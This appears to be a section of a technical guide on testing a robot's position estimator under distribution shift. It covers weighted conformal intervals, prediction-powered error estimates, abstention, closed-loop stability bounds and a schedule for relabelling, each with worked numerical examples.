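Small tests are more informative when all the estimators are run on the same cases, because only the cases on which two estimators differ help show which is better. Suppose that, out of twenty cases, only the adapted estimator succeeds on eight and only the old one succeeds on one. If neither were better, a result at least this favourable to the adapted estimator would occur 2% of the time.

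Twenty labels can be enough for a comparison like this one, but not for a search through many model designs. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) studies the choice among nested classes of classifiers, such as networks of increasing width. The transfer exponent ρ can differ from class to class, and so can the target error of the best source classifier. A larger class may therefore transfer better or worse than a smaller one. Someone who knew these quantities could pick the right class, but the paper proves that no procedure using only the samples can always match that choice, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

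The proof uses two classes with different exponents and arranges the data so that, with probability at least 7/8, neither sample contains anything that distinguishes them. With exponents of 1 and 2, and 10,000 source examples, the argument applies for up to 17 target labels. Ignoring constants, knowing the right class would reduce the target error from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Hanneke and colleagues show that a more modest result is achievable. Their procedure uses the source data to choose the model class, then compares the resulting classifier with a target-trained one on held-out target examples. It keeps the source-trained classifier unless it does worse by more than a margin, which is smaller when the two classifiers seldom disagree. The practical lesson is to settle the network's size and design on source data and save the target labels for one comparison at the end.

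### Intervals that allow for the shift

Even a well-tested estimator is sometimes wrong, so a system can act more safely if each estimate comes with a reliable margin of error. *Conformal prediction* supplies one for any estimator. The developer computes the errors |y − f(x)| on held-out calibration examples and reports f(x) ± t, where t is one of the larger errors. With 99 calibration examples, for instance, t could be the 90th smallest error. When a new example's error is ranked with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This percentage is called the interval's *coverage*.

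The argument needs the new example to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended it to covariate shift by weighting the errors with the density ratio w(x):

1. Train f on one part of the source data and compute its errors on the rest.
2. Give each calibration error the weight w of its observation, and give the new observation x its own weight w(x).
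3. Divide all the weights by their total.
4. Starting from the smallest error, add up the calibration weights until the sum reaches 90%. The error at which this happens is t.
5. If the sum never reaches 90%, the interval is unlimited.

The new observation's weight is included in the total but not in the sum, as if its error were infinite. For the two-value brightness sensor, 45 bright and 5 dim calibration readings, weighted 1/9 and 9, have a combined weight of 50. A new dim reading adds 9, which is 15% of the new total of 59. The sum can then reach only 85% of the total, which is too low for a finite t, so the only valid interval is the whole corridor. With 90 bright and 10 dim readings, the sum can reach 92%, and t is finite but at least as large as the largest of the ten dim errors.

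Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, drawing the test cases so that some inputs became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 90.2% on average without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with ratios estimated by a domain classifier. Coverage with weighting varied more from split to split than it had without the shift, because the effective sample size was smaller.

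Errors in the estimated weights can reduce an interval's coverage. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) cites a result that the average loss of coverage is at most E_P|ŵ(x) − w(x)|, the mean error of the estimated weights. If the developer gives dim readings a weight of 8.5 instead of 9, and bright ones 1/6 instead of 1/9, the mean error is only 0.1, but the bound allows the average coverage of a 90% interval to fall as low as 80%.

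Wang and Goel cap the weights while fitting them, not afterwards. The share of the target distribution lost to the cap is one minus the average capped weight, so the developer can estimate it and raise the nominal coverage by the same amount. They tested this on photographs from wildlife cameras, using sets of possible species instead of intervals. Each of the 30 trials used 20 source locations and 20 new ones. At a nominal 80%, unweighted sets included the true species clearly too rarely. The weighted methods were close to 80% on average, and the capped version's coverage varied least, but with caps of 40 and 80 it fell well below the target coverage.

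**One calibration set.** A 90% guarantee that averages over all possible calibration sets may not hold for the one the developer has. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the spread of actual coverage across calibration sets depends on E_P[w²], which also determines the effective sample size. For the two-value sensor, E_P[w²] is 8.1. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, coverage with 1,000 calibration examples has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 86%. Setting the target at about 94% would keep coverage above 90% for 95% of calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) turns this kind of adjustment into a finite-sample guarantee, including for estimated ratios. If the ratios are estimated, a developer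 who uses resampling to find the spread has to re-estimate the weights for each resample, because Pournaderi shows that holding them fixed gives the wrong answer.

**Uneven coverage.** *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) points out that weighting restores only average coverage. At night, 90% of the two-value sensor's readings are dim, so intervals that contain the true position for every dim reading and no bright reading would still have 90% coverage.

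*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the weighted method assumes covariate shift, which doesn't hold in case B. With sensor noise of 0.2 units, every daytime error is small, so the 90% interval is about ±0.33 m whatever the weights, and at night it contains the true position about 1% of the time. Pournaderi derives a test for whether covariate shift holds, which compares the weighted source errors with errors on labelled target examples. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) says there is still no check of when estimated weights can be trusted. It also found that a domain classifier with more accurate weights can give a less accurate report of coverage.

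With labels from the target distribution, the weights are unnecessary. Nine randomly sampled night labels are enough for an unweighted 90% interval, with t set to the largest of the nine errors. For the unadapted rule in case B, that interval would extend several metres on each side, correctly reflecting how inaccurate the rule is at night.

### Estimating the error rate from labels and predictions

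*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few labels with many unlabelled observations to estimate an average, such as the target risk. The developer needs a model g(x) that predicts the loss on each observation, for example from the estimator's confidence. The estimate is

λ · (average of g over the unlabelled observations) + average of (loss − λ · g) over the labelled ones

where λ sets how much to rely on the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic evaluation metrics, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if g is biased.

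Suppose g predicts an average error rate of 10% over 2,000 unlabelled night images. On 20 randomly chosen labelled night images, g predicts 12%, but the estimator is wrong on 25%. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 10 + (25 − 12) = 23%. On the labelled images, g's predictions are 13 points too low, so the estimate adds 13 points to the 10%. The result is below 25% because g's predictions indicate that the labelled images were slightly harder than average.

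The gain depends on the correlation r between predicted and actual losses. With plentiful unlabelled data and the best λ, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the labels alone. Twenty labels then give the same variance as about 27 labels alone at r = 0.5, and about 105 at r = 0.9. In case B, a model trained on daytime errors predicts the same small loss everywhere, so the two averages of g cancel and the estimate is the average over the labels. The silent failure removes the benefit but leaves the estimate no worse than using the labels alone, which is an advantage over estimates made without labels.

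*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that the usual method assumes labelled and unlabelled observations come from the same distribution. Labelling the strangest images first breaks that assumption. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to covariate shift between the two samples. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses a full distribution over possible answers, which contains more information than a single prediction. Even with these extensions, twenty labels are too few to certify a rare failure. If none of the twenty is a failure, they provide little information about how well g predicts failures, and the 14% limit from the first table is the safer figure to report.

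### Abstention and independent sensors

An estimator can also *abstain*, returning no answer so that the system falls back on something else, such as another sensor or a lower speed. The developer might have it abstain when the conformal interval is too wide for the task, or when a domain classifier places the observation outside the source support. Test results then have to include how often the estimator answers as well as how often its answers fail. If it answers in ten of twenty test cases, only those ten can be used to measure its failure rate.

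*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) connects abstention to control. Their method turns each perceived position into a set of positions that very probably contains the true one, then searches for a controller that is safe for the whole set. When the search fails, the method lists the perceived positions responsible. They suggest using this list to improve the perception system, but it would also show where the robot should fall back. Limiting caution to where it is needed remains difficult under shift. Wang and Goel raise the nominal coverage for every input and leave the task of separating a small set of doubtful inputs from the rest to future work.

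All these rules use only the observation, so they fail in case B, where the night readings are ordinary. An independent sensor can still reveal the error. Suppose the robot can detect a magnetic strip on the floor 3 m from the lamp. The brightness reading there is 7 by day but 3.5 under the dimmed lamp, so the estimator returns 6.5 m even though the strip is at 3 m. The robot can abstain from then on, and it has also collected a label with no extra effort.

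A second sensor can supply many such labels, even if it is a poor one. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, train a camera-based estimator using a simple, noisy sensor and rely on the noise to average out over many examples. Their bound on the resulting loss of control performance shrinks slowly, as T^(−1/(p+4)) for T examples and p measured coordinates. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples for one coordinate and 128 times as many for three.

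### When estimates decide where the robot goes

So far the tests have used recorded observations. In use, the robot acts on its estimates, and its actions determine what it observes next. Under the dimmed lamp the daytime rule returns 5 + y/2, which is never below 5 m. A robot sent to 4 m therefore always estimates that it is too far from the lamp and keeps driving until it hits the end wall.

Letting the estimates steer the robot changes the typical error as well as the route, even with the same estimator and lamp. In the recordings for case B, the robot moved as it does by day, and the typical error was 3.7 m. When the estimates steer it toward the same places, it ends up at the wall on nine trips out of ten, because nine-tenths of its destinations lie within 5 m of the lamp. The error at the wall is 5 m, and the typical error at the end of a trip is 4.8 m.

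A good adapted estimator also changes the robot's routes, so a certificate from data recorded under the old estimator may not cover the new one. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, make the same point about controllers, and show how to keep the loop under control. Their argument combines two inequalities:

error ≤ R₀ + S · (distance from the training positions)

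distance from the training positions ≤ D + Φ · error

R₀ is the largest error at the training positions, and S is how fast the error can grow with distance from them. D is how far the planned route departs from those positions, and Φ is how strongly the controller turns errors in the estimate into errors in position. Substituting the second line into the first gives

error ≤ (R₀ + S·D)/(1 − S·Φ), provided that S·Φ < 1

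With R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.5, D = 0.2 m and Φ = 1, the error stays below 0.4 m. At Φ = 1.8 the limit is 2 m, and at Φ = 2 there is none, because each error can now produce a deviation that causes an equally large error. (The bound on S also has to hold out to the distances that the robot reaches.)

In simulated driving, controllers designed with this condition stayed near the training data, while standard ones drove the system away from it until the estimator failed. The condition makes the controller more cautious and requires dense sampling around the training positions to measure S. The guarantee also assumes a fixed observation model, so it no longer holds if the lamp dims.

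The loop can be unsafe even when the estimator's average error is low. Dean and Recht construct an unstable system whose estimator is perfect throughout its tested range except at a single point. A random test would almost never include that point, but if the system passes through it, the system leaves the tested range and keeps moving further away.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, remove the dependence on the route by calibrating for the worst case. Their four-legged robot must cross a room without hitting chairs, and a pretrained network draws boxes around the chairs it detects. In each of, say, 400 calibration rooms, they find how much the boxes must grow to enclose every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed set. Conformal prediction over rooms then gives an enlargement that suffices in a new room with the chosen probability. This guarantee holds whichever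 path the planner chooses, as long as it uses only those viewpoints, because the enlargement accounts for all of them.

For a guaranteed safety rate of 85%, the boxes grew by 0.73 m. A version that averaged over viewpoints enlarged them by only 0.02 m. In 30 real layouts, the first version kept the robot safe in 90%. With the second, the boxes missed part of an obstacle in every layout, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. The 30 trials alone show only that the first version's safety rate is above 76%, at 95% confidence, so the 85% guarantee depends on the calibration rooms. The guarantee also assumes that the chairs don't move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The method from Dixit and colleagues therefore handles changes in viewpoint but not changes in lighting.

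An adapted estimator needs to be tested while its output controls the robot. A developer can first run it alongside the old one without acting on its output. This safely catches gross errors, but it does not show how the estimates would affect where the robot goes and therefore the estimator's later inputs. The next step is supervised runs at low speed, with labels collected in the places the robot reaches.

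### A schedule for labelling and retesting

| When | What to label | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | At least 20 random target cases that played no part in fitting | Compare the unadapted, target-only and adapted estimators on old and new conditions |
| First runs with the adapted estimator in control | Cases from separate runs | Repeat the test on the places the robot now visits |
| Every day | Two random cases | Add them to a running record of failures |
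| After an input alarm, or a change of sensor, software, controller or route | A new batch spread across the range of readings | Find out which kind of shift it is before refitting |
| After each refit | New random cases | Test again, and move the old test cases to the training set |

Labelling two examples a day by hand can catch a large failure quickly, but it cannot keep a strict guarantee up to date. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, a week's 14 labels have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If the rate rises to only 5%, detecting a failure with similar confidence takes about 59 labels, or a month. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 labels, or five months, and by then the earliest labels come from a different season.

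New test cases matter after each refit because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. A version that fails on 10% of cases has only a 4% chance of getting through a 30-case test without a failure. If twenty such versions are run on the same test and their failures are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one passes.

Strips on the floor can supply many more labels than a person with a tape measure, but only where they are placed. Labels from a single strip at 5 m would never show that the lamp had moved to the other end.
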